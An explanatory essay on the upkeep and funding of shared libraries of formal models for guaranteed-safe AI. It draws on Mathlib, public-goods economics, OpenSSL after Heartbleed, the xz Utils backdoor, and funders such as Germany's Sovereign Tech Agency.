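# Who maintains and pays for shared libraries of formal models

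## Shared libraries of formal models and why their upkeep is underfunded

A formal model is a description of a system in a language precise enough for a computer to check reasoning about it. Engineers already write such models for aircraft controllers. Some AI safety researchers want many more, covering systems such as roads, power grids or the human body, so that developers can prove what an AI system will and will not do in those settings. Good models take a lot of work to write but are easy to copy, so it makes sense to share them in libraries. But a library needs maintenance for as long as people rely on it, and its users always have a reason to let someone else pay.

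### Formal models, proof assistants and libraries

Suppose a water tank may hold at most 1,000 litres. A pump adds between 0 and 3 litres a second, and a drain removes 5 litres a second while it is open. Every ten seconds a controller reads the level, opening the drain if it is at least 950 litres and closing it otherwise. Translated into a suitable language, these statements would be a formal model, and one can prove from them that a tank that starts below 950 litres never overflows. If a reading is below 950, the drain is shut and the pump can add at most 30 litres before the next reading, so the level stays under 980. If a reading is between 950 and 980, the drain is open and the level drops by at least 2 litres a second. In both cases the next reading is below 980, so the same argument applies to every later interval.

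The proof is correct, but it assumes that the pump delivers 3 litres a second. If someone fits a pump that delivers 7, the tank can overflow even with the drain wide open. The proof will still pass a computer check, because it is about the model, which still describes the old pump.

For anything much larger than a tank, people write the proof in a proof assistant, software that checks each step. A small part of this software, the kernel, does the final checking, so anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if that was a stranger or an AI system.

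Few people build a formal model from nothing. Even the tank argument uses numbers, inequalities and induction, and a more realistic tank would need differential equations. These come from a library, which is a shared, versioned collection of definitions, models and proofs that other projects build on. Every major proof assistant has at least one, according to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019). That paper describes the early years of Mathlib, a library of mathematics for the proof assistant Lean. Mathlib's users began it in 2017 without any central organisation. It had reached 1.9 million lines by 2025, when Baanen, Ballard and colleagues described in *Growing Mathlib* how they maintain it.

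Mathlib holds theorems, which stay proved once the kernel has accepted them. A library of formal models of pumps, patients and power lines would be riskier, because its statements may be false about the world even if every proof built on them is valid. Such a library would therefore probably need at least as much work as Mathlib does.

### Why guaranteed-safe AI would need shared models

The demand for such libraries comes largely from guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this name to a family of proposals with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof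 or only an upper limit on the probability of failure. In the tank example, the pump and drain make up the world model, the 1,000-litre limit is the specification, the controller takes the place of the AI system, and the two-case argument is the certificate.

In the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the world model for a self-driving car includes the car's other components, other road users and the weather, and the one for a medical diagnosis system includes a model of the human body. A company would probably not model human physiology from scratch for one product, nor would a regulator audit twenty rival versions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using approximate models as modules of one another, much as physics treats fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would give, and they place models that human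 experts have fully audited well above machine-learned models that nobody can inspect. Such an audit is expensive enough to make it worth doing once and sharing the result. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann lists the stewardship of an open-source commons for such models among the questions still to settle.

Small errors in a shared model can greatly weaken the safety guarantees that depend on it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a system proved safe over n steps relative to that model. In the real world, the system then stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the guarantee is only 37 per cent. Correcting the model until ε falls to 0.0001 raises the guarantee to 90 per cent without any change to the AI system or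 the proof.

### What upkeep consists of

Formal libraries need a lot of human attention, even though the kernel rejects invalid proofs automatically. Van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis (2020) explained why in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*. Logical consistency is easy to check, but it usually takes an expert to judge whether a contribution fits the rest of the library, and most large libraries take up a great deal of their experts' time. In Mathlib, every proposed change, or pull request, is reviewed. Anyone may comment, a group of trusted reviewers can recommend approval, and about 30 maintainers make the final decision. They check whether the new material is in the right place, whether the documentation makes sense and whether others will be able to use the design, because the same mathematics can be formalized in several ways, some far more awkward than others. A reviewer of the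 tank model would also have to check where the figure of 3 litres a second came from.

Correcting an error in a shared model affects the work that depends on it. Someone who changes the pump's figure from 3 to 7 has to find every proof that used it and warn the people who relied on those proofs. Mathlib has a process for the mildest form of this problem. When a maintainer renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months, and anyone who uses it gets a warning with the new name. That grace period suits a renaming, but it would be a poor policy for a pump model that was dangerously wrong.

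A library also has to be updated when its tools change. Lean has a new release every month, and Mathlib's maintainers follow its nightly versions to avoid having to fix all the breakages at once. The largest such change was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which for practical purposes is a different language. The work of converting Mathlib served mainly to keep its existing mathematics usable. Baanen and colleagues report that after long preparation, volunteers and staff converted about a million lines in ten months, roughly a dozen files a day. To keep up that pace, they left notes wherever a faithful translation failed, and by the summer of 2023 there were well over 5,000. Three people cleared more than two thirds of them in early 2025, and about 1,500 remained.

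The rest of the work is testing, documentation, hosting and releases, which are easy to underrate. A server times every change to Mathlib's main version, and a bot reports any measurement that moves by 5 per cent or more. Automatic checks enforce a style guide and require a summary at the top of each file. A weekly script counts known workarounds that still need proper fixes. A contributor, Yuyang Zhao, reorganised part of the algebra so that the library compiled 6 per cent faster. The dashboard that maintainers use to follow the queue of pull requests also needs maintenance, since it consists of about 4,500 lines of Python.

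A library is built once, but its upkeep has to be funded every year. Suppose a library costs £2 million to build and £400,000 a year to maintain (both figures are invented). After five years, maintenance has cost as much as construction. To fund it permanently from an endowment earning 4 per cent above inflation, a donor would need to set aside £10 million, five times the cost of building the library. A grant committee can judge a building project by what it produces, but upkeep has less to show because its best result is that nothing broke. At Mathlib, many contributors are volunteers or work on the library as a side project, and most maintainers fit it around teaching, administration or supervision.

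### Why the users pay too little

Economists classify goods by rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if one can keep people from using it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob and Sally cannot both eat the same grain of rice, but they can both enjoy a Bruckner symphony. Goods that are neither rival nor excludable are public goods, and the files of an openly licensed library fit this definition well. If the same files were behind a members' login, they would be a club good, which is excludable but non-rival. Whether a library is a public good therefore depends partly on how it is licensed.

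How much of a public good should there be? Paul Samuelson, who brought the theory into modern economics in 1954, gave the standard answer. Because everyone uses the same unit, one adds up what an extra unit is worth to each user, and provides more until that sum has fallen to the cost of the extra unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MBᵢ is the marginal benefit to user i and MC is the marginal cost. For a public good, the comparison is between the cost and the combined value to everybody, whereas for a loaf of bread it is between the price and the value to the one person who eats it.

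Suppose 20 firms rely on one library of models. Maintaining it means paying reviewers £100,000 a year each, and every additional reviewer adds somewhat less value than the one before.

| Reviewer | Yearly value to one firm | Yearly value to all 20 firms | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £20,000 | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| Second | £14,000 | £280,000 | £100,000 |
| Third | £9,000 | £180,000 | £100,000 |
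| Fourth | £7,000 | £140,000 | £100,000 |
| Fifth | £3,000 | £60,000 | £100,000 |

Under Samuelson's condition, the best number of reviewers is four, because a fifth reviewer would cost more than they are worth to all the firms combined. Four reviewers cost £400,000, and each of the 20 firms values their work at £50,000, for a total benefit of £1 million. No firm would gain by paying alone, because it would spend £400,000 to get £50,000 of benefit. Even the first reviewer is worth only a fifth of the salary to any one firm. If all 20 firms split the bill equally, each pays £20,000 and is £30,000 better off. But a firm that doesn't pay while the others do is £50,000 better off, so each firm would rather leave the bill to the others.

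This is the free rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines it as a situation in which a member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, the member's own contribution costs more than it brings back to that member, and holding back has little effect on what the others do. The last condition can fail in small groups. If only eight of the 20 firms were paying, each would owe £50,000 and just break even, and each would know that its departure would leave the others with a loss. With 20 firms paying, one departure raises the others' share by about £1,000, which they may well accept. David Hume observed in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but that a thousand will each look for a pretext to leave the work to the rest.

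People are somewhat less calculating than this. In a typical laboratory version, ten students receive €10 each and secretly decide how much to put into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone gives everything, each goes home with €20, while a lone holdout would get €28. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions usually come to between 40 and 60 per cent of the best possible total, then decline as the game is repeated, though never to zero. Talking face to face raises contributions. Companies may behave differently from students with €10, but the decline is worrying for upkeep, which needs funding every year.

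### The usual remedies

A government can pay for upkeep out of taxes, as John Stuart Mill recommended for lighthouses. To set the right budget, it has to know what upkeep is worth to users, but users will understate this if they expect to be taxed in proportion to their answer. The Groves-Clarke mechanism removes the incentive to lie by paying each participant the sum of everyone else's stated net benefits. The government would have to pay the 20 firms £570,000 each, or £11.4 million in all, to settle on a budget of £400,000. Cheaper variants exist, but they involve some waste. The users of an open library also live in many countries, and each government can wait for another to pay, just as each firm can. There is less reason to fear that public money will simply drive out private money. Studies of public radio found that a dollar from the government reduced private giving by 12 to 19 cents.

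Sometimes one large user can pay for the whole library. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group privileged if some member would gain from the good even after bearing its full cost. Wikisum's *Olson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, contrasts this with latent groups, in which any member can decline to contribute without making a noticeable difference. A privileged group gets its good, but depends on one member's budget and view of what deserves attention.

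Olson's remedy for large voluntary organisations was to offer members something that outsiders cannot have. British lighthouses worked partly on this principle. Ships could see the light without paying, but they needed a berth, and the ports collected the dues. A library could leave its files open and sell early warnings of errors, training or a seat on the committee that sets priorities. These extras must be worth the fee by themselves, and providing them takes staff time away from review. A competing consultancy could also sell support for the open files and contribute nothing to their upkeep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a shopping centre provides free parking and a second centre opens next door without a car park, lets its customers use the first one's, and charges lower prices. Closing the files would prevent such free riding, but it would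 also shut out people who might have found mistakes.

Conditional pledges address the fear of paying alone. Each firm promises £20,000, and the promise binds only if all 20 sign. No firm can free ride, because a single refusal cancels the arrangement, but one slow legal department can also block it. A lower threshold, such as ten firms paying £40,000 each, is easier to reach but gives firms a reason to hold out and let ten others pay. Experiments suggest the same trade-off. In one that Isaac, Walker and Thomas published in 1984, higher thresholds drew larger contributions but were met less often.

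If a sponsor matches a firm's contribution pound for pound, the firm's cost of hiring a reviewer halves to £50,000, but even the first reviewer is worth only £20,000 to it. The sponsor would have to cover 80 per cent of the cost before one firm acting alone would hire the first reviewer, and 93 per cent before it would hire the fourth.

Quadratic funding is a form of matching that favours many small contributions over one large one. The organiser adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to set the total, and a sponsor makes up the difference. If each of the 20 firms gives £1,000, the library receives £400,000, of which the sponsor supplies £380,000. An extra pound from any firm then adds about £20 to the total, so each firm faces a twentieth of the real price, or £5,000 per reviewer. It would want the fourth reviewer (worth £7,000 to it) but not the fifth (£3,000), which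 agrees with Samuelson's condition. The scheme needs someone to provide the £380,000, and it is open to fraud, because a firm that would attract no match by giving £20,000 under its own name could attract the full £380,000 by posing as 20 separate donors.

### Files that everyone can share and hours that nobody can

A library's files can be shared without being used up, unlike the work behind them. Copying costs next to nothing, so a new user of the files takes nothing from existing users. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) goes further and argues that such resources gain value as more people join. However, an afternoon that a reviewer spends on a model of a pump is no longer available for a model of a valve.

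Nadia Eghbal's book on open-source software, as quoted in *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020), describes code as a public good but says its production works like a commons, where attention is the rival resource and maintainers cannot stop users from "bidding for their attention". *Open Source is four kinds of economic goods* instead classes maintainers' attention as a private good, both rival and excludable. Which description fits probably depends on the project's rules. Maintainers are free to ignore strangers, so their attention is excludable in principle, but they give up much of that freedom when they invite everyone to submit changes and feel obliged to answer them. Mathlib is a project of this kind, and had about 1,500 open pull requests in 2025.

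The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied resources that are rival and hard to fence off, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found many communities that had avoided exhausting them without a state takeover or division into private property, contrary to the usual prediction. Asparouhova, who published the book on open source under the name Eghbal, applied these findings to software, arguing that producing digital public goods often has rival properties even when using them does not. Titus Brown and colleagues identified effort as the common-pool resource of open online projects. *Following Ostrom-Eghbal-Brown into thinking about open source sustainability* combines that idea with Ostrom's test of sustainability, which is that on average, people must not withdraw the resource faster than it renews itself.

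Mathlib has several of the arrangements that communities that passed the test tended to share. It has a clear boundary, since only maintainers can approve a change. Users monitor the resource themselves, with a dashboard that shows how long each pull request has waited. Regular review meetings train new reviewers, which helps replenish the supply. Ostrom also found that in lasting systems people contribute in proportion to the benefits they take, and open libraries are weak on this point. A company can build a product on the files and send in reports and requests that take up reviewers' time, without doing any reviewing itself. Expertise in a library also fades if nobody exercises it, whereas fish stocks often recover when people leave them alone. Rules for allocating reviewers' attention help to prevent waste, but somebody still has to pay for more reviewing time.

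### Whether large users would pay anyway

If large companies come to depend on these models, they may look after the library for their own sake, because an error could cost them a fortune. A company that keeps a private, improved copy of a library has to reconcile it with every new version. Baanen and colleagues observe that if projects fall too far behind Mathlib, contributing their results back may become impossible. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to contribute their improvements early. One person's generosity can also encourage others to give. When a public radio station told callers about another donor's large gift, they pledged more.

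Suppose one of the 20 firms is ten times the size of the others and values everything ten times as highly. Four reviewers are now worth £500,000 to this firm, more than their full cost, so it would pay for all four if the only alternative were none. But it can usually choose how many to hire. The first two are worth £200,000 and £140,000 to it, and the third only £90,000, which is less than a reviewer costs, so it stops at two. The smaller firms would gain from a third and a fourth, but none of them gains enough to hire one. The library therefore gets half the upkeep it should have, and that upkeep is likely to go to the parts the large firm uses.

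Two large firms may do worse than one, since each can wait for the other to pay. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup able to profit from paying has its own collective action problem, and that it cannot punish free riders by stopping work without harming itself. The payer also gains no advantage over competitors, who can download the corrected pump model the same day. *Communal resources in open source software development* describes a temporary monopoly on the result as the usual way to make private investment in knowledge worthwhile. An open library has given up that monopoly. Much of the internet used the encryption library OpenSSL while very few people worked on it, which suggests that heavy dependence does not by itself bring funding.

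The 20 firms' self-interest also leaves out the people living downhill, who bear part of the damage when the tank overflows. Samuelson's sum should include the value of their safety as well as each firm's £50,000. When a model's whole purpose is to prevent harm to outsiders, even firms that paid exactly what upkeep was worth to them would pay too little.

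## Critical open-source software and the programmes that pay for its maintenance

The encryption library OpenSSL had banks, phone makers and web companies among its users, but in early 2014 it had only one full-time developer.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

According to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking*, 11 developers gave much of their time to OpenSSL, and only one, Stephen Henson, had no other job. Steve Marquess, who raised the money, described the finances in a 2014 essay carried by Zeus News. The OpenSSL Software Foundation, a company that existed to bring in income for the project, received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue estimated that this would pay for roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. At the foundation's own consulting rate of $250 an hour, the donations would have paid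 for eight hours.

The foundation's total revenue never passed $1 million in a year, and most of it came from contract work. Companies hired individual developers to add features to OpenSSL or make it run on unusual hardware. Almost none of the contracts covered releases, code review or general tidying. Marquess thought that some of the paid work made the library worse. US defence agencies had paid for a decade to certify a version of OpenSSL under FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for cryptographic products. That work required awkward changes to the code and took developers away from the main library. More contracts would not have helped, because about $100,000 of signed orders were already waiting for a developer with time to do them.

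Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL that let an attacker read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and private keys. It had been in released versions for two years. The programmer who made the mistake had co-written the specification of the feature concerned, and the OpenSSL team had reviewed the code. Companies and government agencies with far larger budgets used the code throughout that time and reported nothing. Nobody can show that a paid reviewer would have caught the bug, so the $2,000 may not explain it. But the flaw did expose how little time went into reviewing software that so many people trusted. bestpractices.dev's *OpenSSL before Heartbleed*, a later scoring of the project as it stood in February 2014, credits it with meeting 9 of 13 basic criteria for a well-run project.

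The publicity brought in about 200 donations in a week, mostly of $5 or $10, totalling around $9,000. The Linux Foundation, an industry body, raised larger sums from companies through its new Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for a security audit and for two people to work full time on OpenSSL for three years. OpenSSL (2023) describes this funding as welcome but always temporary. The project then tried sponsorship, but the income varied too much from year to year for it to hire anyone, and contracts for specific features were no steadier.

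Support contracts have been OpenSSL's main source of funding since 2020. By August 2023 it had just over 70 of them, enough to pay eight people full time. The project now has a commercial corporation and a nonprofit foundation. In its report for 2025, the OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reports a staff of 21, a customer renewal rate of 86 per cent, and support contracts as its only source of revenue. The foundation accepts donations, and in its first annual report the OpenSSL Foundation (2024) thanked Bloomberg, Microsoft, Mercedes-Benz and others for helping it expand its paid staff.

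Anyone can still download OpenSSL for free. Customers pay for technical help, for fixes to old versions that the project no longer maintains for everyone, and for the right to use its FIPS certificate under their own brand. These are the kind of members-only extras that Olson recommended. One of them is the certification that Marquess complained about, but the income now supports general work too.

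OpenSSL's contribution statistics for 2025 give some idea of what the staff do:

| Who did the work | Share of commits (recorded changes) | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The two OpenSSL bodies | 49.9% | 71.8% |
| Other companies | 29.5% | 26.0% |
| Individuals | 20.6% | 2.2% |

People without institutional backing write a fifth of the changes but do almost none of the reviewing. If a library of formal models followed the same pattern, volunteers might well supply new models, but someone would have to employ reviewers. OpenSSL took six years after Heartbleed to find an income that could support such people, even though it had a certificate to sell. A library of road or physiology models would have something comparable to sell only if regulators or insurers asked for certified versions.

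### How xz Utils changed hands

OpenSSL had too few developers, but they knew and trusted one another. XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, instead relied on Lasse Collin, who had maintained it unpaid and mostly alone for more than a decade.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches. The following spring, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that patches were waiting too long and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He reminded the critics that this was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. One of the critics answered with sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the work. The complaining accounts were probably part of the same operation as Jia Tan.

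By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a release. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor, which would have let whoever controlled it into many of the servers that installed that version. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March while investigating why logins on a test machine had become about half a second slower. Most Linux distributions had not yet put the new version into their stable releases.

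Collin did roughly what people advise an overloaded maintainer to do. He found a willing helper, Jia Tan, watched the helper's work for months and gradually granted more access. Jia Tan's contributions over that time were mostly good, so a longer trial might have changed nothing. Collin lacked a trusted colleague who could review Jia Tan's releases or tell him that the complaints were unreasonable. A salary for Collin alone would have relieved his exhaustion, but Jia Tan would still have had only one person to persuade.

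Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund surveyed 536 open-source maintainers in the spring of 2024 and found that 31 per cent worked alone on their projects (Swillus 2024, *What open source maintainers shared with us*). The maintainer of XZ Utils had also worked alone before Jia Tan joined the project and put a backdoor in it. In a library of formal models, a proof assistant's kernel would give little protection against a similar attacker, who could change a pump's flow in a model from 7 litres a second to 3 and leave every proof valid.

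### What open source is worth and what its maintainers earn

The best-known estimate of open source's value comes from a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, which the Linux Foundation sponsored. They counted the lines of code in widely used packages, leaving out operating systems. *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source* explains that they then used wage data and COCOMO II, a standard model of programming effort, to estimate the cost of writing that code again.

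This put the cost of rewriting every package once at about $4.15 billion. If every company had to rewrite every package it uses, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for this second figure. Open Path's *Questioning the value of open source software* quotes Nagle's own summary that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source.

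The $8.8 trillion figure is so much larger than the $4.15 billion because it counts the same work once for every company that uses it. A package that costs $1 million to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $1 million to the smaller total and $2 billion to the larger. In practice, some of those companies would buy a commercial product, others would share the cost of writing a replacement, and many would do without. The $8.8 trillion is therefore probably far more than users would pay. It also can't serve as the marginal benefit in Samuelson's condition, which concerns the value of adding one more reviewer, not of having the whole library. The $4.15 billion is a sounder figure, but it covers only the cost of writing the software, not of maintaining it.

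Perhaps more usefully, about 95 per cent of the larger figure traces back to only some 3,000 developers, according to Heise's *Harvard study*. Paying that many people $120,000 a year would cost $360 million, which is a large sum for a foundation but a small one for the software industry.

Many maintainers earn nothing for this work. In the German survey, 33 per cent of respondents were unpaid but wanted to be paid, and about 30 per cent received some money but too little to live on. More than half had over ten years' professional experience, so they could presumably have earned a good salary elsewhere for the same hours.

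Maintainers of the programming language Rust gave similar answers in November 2025. *Funding team progress update* (Matsakis, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of respondents had some funding for their work on Rust, including those who got only a minimal monthly amount. About as many had never had any. Contributors spent an average of around 40 hours a month on the project. Both surveys came from organisations preparing to pay maintainers, so people who wanted money had more reason to respond, and the true share who want pay may be lower.

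The Rust project has since set up a fund for what it calls maintainers in residence. They will get year-long contracts for reviewing, sorting bug reports and other work that has no natural corporate sponsor. The full-time rate is $10,000 a month. By the summer of 2026 the fund had raised $350,000, enough to pay just under three full-time maintainers for a year. Thirty-four people had expressed interest, though many wanted part-time work. The funding team expects to renew the contracts but can't promise to, and it is considering up to three months' extra pay for anyone whose contract ends. If everyone received the full three months, the fund could pay two full-time maintainers and have $50,000 left.

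### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

The German government pays for this kind of work on a larger scale. It launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, shortly after a flaw in Log4j, a logging library that volunteers maintained, had put companies and governments around the world at risk. The fund has since become the main programme of a public body, the Sovereign Tech Agency. Its yearly budget rose from €3.5 million in 2022 to €11.5 million in 2023 and €17 million in 2024, according to *Funding open source* (2025) by OSOR, the European Commission's observatory for open-source software.

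The fund awards contracts under public procurement law, so legally the government is buying a service. Contracts are worth at least €50,000 and have reached €1 million. They last 6 to 24 months, and the agency pays as the project reaches agreed milestones. Contractors can be anywhere in the world. The funded work on curl, a data-transfer tool in billions of devices, included working through 122 known bugs.

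This suits a backlog better than permanent upkeep. A contractor can work through 122 bugs, but reviewing for a library has no final milestone. The agency has had a two-year agreement with the economics ministry, but the German parliament votes on its budget every year, which according to OSOR limits how far ahead it can commit. By late 2024 the fund had received 500 applications for a total of €114 million and had provided €23.5 million, according to Heise's *More than funding*.

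A second programme, the Sovereign Tech Fellowship, pays individuals directly. It began with six people in 2025 and has 14 in 2026, including community managers and technical writers. One fellow maintains the Freedesktop specifications, shared documents that help applications work across different Linux desktops. Of the work the agency funds, these specifications are perhaps the closest to a library of models, because many independent projects build on them and someone has to decide what they contain. In *Sovereign Tech Fellowship for Freedesktop Tasks*, Matthias (2026) plans to clear a large backlog of bug reports and proposed changes, improve the procedures and record which desktops follow which specification. He hopes that faster replies will attract co-maintainers, and he is trying to do as much as he can before the fellowship ends.

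The Sovereign Tech Agency was still signing contracts at the end of 2026. On 2 December, the FreeBSD Foundation announced a €464,160 contract to improve how the FreeBSD operating system handles demanding business workloads (Dickison, 2026, *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*). This sounds more like new capability than maintenance, though the line between the two is often unclear in such contracts.

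The Sovereign Tech Agency is also piloting a European version of the fund, and its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* (2026) collected suggestions of important technologies until 30 November 2026. Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) reports that the proposal behind the pilot asked for at least €350 million from the EU's next multi-year budget, and that the people who wrote it thought even this was too little to meet the need.

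### Grants for research software

Libraries of formal models would probably resemble scientific software more than curl, since their users would include many researchers and their maintainers would often work at universities. Three funders have had programmes for scientific software.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, began its Essential Open Source Software for Science grants in 2019. The first round gave about $5 million in one-year grants of $50,000 to $250,000. Later rounds offered up to $400,000 over two years. The grants have covered maintenance, documentation and community work as well as new features, which is unusual for a science funder. A sixth round followed in 2024. The Initiative has since made Biohub, its group of biology research institutes, the main focus of its giving, and a seventh round is uncertain.

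The US National Science Foundation supports open-source software through two programmes. Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation pays research teams to build and extend software, with up to $600,000 over three years for a small project and up to $5 million over five years for a large one. Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems, which started in 2022, pays for the organisation around software that already exists. A team can get up to $300,000 for a year of planning, then up to $1.5 million over two years to set up governance, recruit contributors and look for lasting income. The money is not meant for developing the software. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut, but neither programme is guaranteed a share of the budget.

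Britain's Software Sustainability Institute, which four universities have run since 2010, mostly pays for people and advice. Its staff train researchers, help projects improve their code and campaign for better treatment of the people who write it. Its fellows each receive a few thousand pounds over a little more than a year, enough for workshops and travel but not to pay a maintainer. In 2025 the Institute also launched a Research Software Maintenance Fund of about £4.8 million. Its own current public funding is due to last until 2028.

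Grantees of these three funders' programmes can list releases, workshops and new users, but nobody seems to have compared the funded projects with similar ones that got no grant, or checked systematically how many still had an active maintainer a few years later.

A grant from the fifth Essential Open Source Software round supported the developer of OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning up messy data. The grant ended in December 2025, and the developer's contract ended at the end of February 2026. OpenRefine's *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) puts the cost of keeping a general-purpose developer at $140,000 to $160,000 a year. The Sloan Foundation turned down a first approach for funding, and the project needed a $25,000 donation from another fund to help cover the year. OpenRefine's advisory committee settled on a budget of about $50,000, with $30,000 for a managing director, whose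 duties include fundraising, and $20,000 for community support. The project has no money for a developer unless it gets a new grant.

OpenRefine is still active, and one case is weak evidence about grantees in general. But its explanation of why the role disappeared matches the German experience that funders prefer technical work with a clear scope and defined milestones to the open-ended work of looking after a project. A library whose main cost is reviewers would have the same difficulty getting funded by almost any of these programmes.

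### What the evaluations measured

The Sovereign Tech Agency has done more than the other funders to find out what its money achieves. Its first evaluation, the Sovereign Tech Fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023), covered a pilot round that gave nine projects six-month contracts of around €200,000. Interviewers from outside the programme team spoke to six projects that had volunteered, and there was no comparison group.

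The projects said the money let them do urgent work sooner and in a more orderly way, including changes to internal architecture that company contracts rarely cover. One set up a round-the-clock emergency rota across time zones. Another paid junior developers to learn maintenance while the senior ones carried on as volunteers. None could charge its usual commercial rate, and some took a 30 per cent cut. The benefits are plausible, but the report appeared in April 2023 and the contracts were due to end in May, so it was too early to tell whether any benefits would last. According to the report, the funding could only begin to lay a foundation for long-term sustainability.

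An evaluation of the fellowship's first year covered all six fellows and was also qualitative. One fellow, who managed the release of Python 3.14, reports 55 releases and 1,401 merged pull requests for the year in *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship* (hugovk.dev), along with helping to train the next release manager. This is good evidence that the fellow worked hard, but it doesn't show how much of the work would have happened without the fellowship. Of these contributions, only the training is likely to reduce the project's dependence on the fellowship.

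The European Commission's Next Generation Internet (NGI) programme is larger. It put about €140 million into more than 1,000 projects over five years, and NGI has published an impact study that assessed their effect on society, among other things. A project that benefits society may still have no maintainer in 2030, and continued maintenance matters more for a library on which safety proofs depend.

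Only one evaluation appears to have used a comparison group. In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) studied the 12 code repositories of four early recipients of German money (curl, the Python Package Index, RubyGems and Fortran's tools). She matched them with 62 unfunded repositories of similar importance, measured by such things as how many other packages depend on them. Using a statistical model, she estimated the ups and downs that the unfunded repositories shared and how closely each funded repository had followed them before its contract. She then projected what each funded repository would have done without the money. The estimated effect is the difference between this projection and what happened. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the funding had no effect.

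| Outcome | Estimated effect of funding | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Merged pull requests | +175% | 0.04 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| New pull requests | +138% | 0.04 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

The funding seems to have made the projects much busier. Domenech Burin concludes that existing contributors did the extra work, since there was no sign of new ones, and that money alone did not remove the shortage of maintainers. Although there is too little data to distinguish it from chance, the estimated increase in closed issues is large. The fall in releases is closer to statistical significance, but the model fitted the earlier release history rather poorly.

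All of these numbers should be treated with caution. The 12 repositories belong to only four projects, and five of the repositories belong to the Python Package Index. The confidence intervals are wide, and Domenech Burin states that she works for the agency. The description of the data also contains an error. It gives 54 quarters of history before funding, but the series starts in 2015, only about 46 quarters before the study appeared. The estimates cover all the time after each contract was signed without separating the paid months from the later ones, so a burst of activity that stopped with the last payment could produce the same average as a smaller improvement that lasted.

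Even a clear result on commits would leave it uncertain how much commits matter. *Individual context-free online community health indicators* (2023) followed open-source projects for a year and found that common measures of activity, taken singly and without context, failed to identify which projects were sustainable. Nineteen of the projects had no funding at any stage, ten had stable funding throughout, and eight had grants that stopped, restarted or began late. A finished, reliable library may have far fewer commits than a troubled one. For a library of formal models, it would be more informative to count the people who can approve a change, or to measure how long reported errors wait for a correction, and to repeat the measurement three years after the grant.

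Researchers who measure the effects of this funding often depend on the funders for their salaries as well as their data. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (Osborne, Boehm and colleagues, 2024) has four authors, one of whom worked for the Sovereign Tech Agency and two of whom had EU funding. The best comparison group would also have to come from a funder. Domenech Burin suggests using projects that the agency shortlisted but could not afford, since they would be far more similar to the funded projects than a matched sample is. She could not use them because they had not consented to research on their data. The agency could ask for that consent on its application form.

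## NIST as keeper of mathematical functions and atomic spectra

Most grants and contracts for open-source maintenance last a year or two, but a government agency can employ people for decades to look after information that others rely on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, has done so for more than a century. It was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Its collections of mathematical formulas and of measurements of the light that atoms absorb and emit are especially relevant to libraries of formal models. In 2025 NIST closed the group that maintained the atomic data.

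### How evaluators choose a value

An engineer designing a steel bridge needs to know how much the steel expands in hot weather, and may find several published figures that disagree. NIST publishes reference data, values that experts have critically evaluated so that other people can rely on them. In *Standard Reference Data*, a 2022 NIST explainer, programme director Robert Hanisch says that an expert has checked whether each data point fits known physics and has a proper uncertainty.

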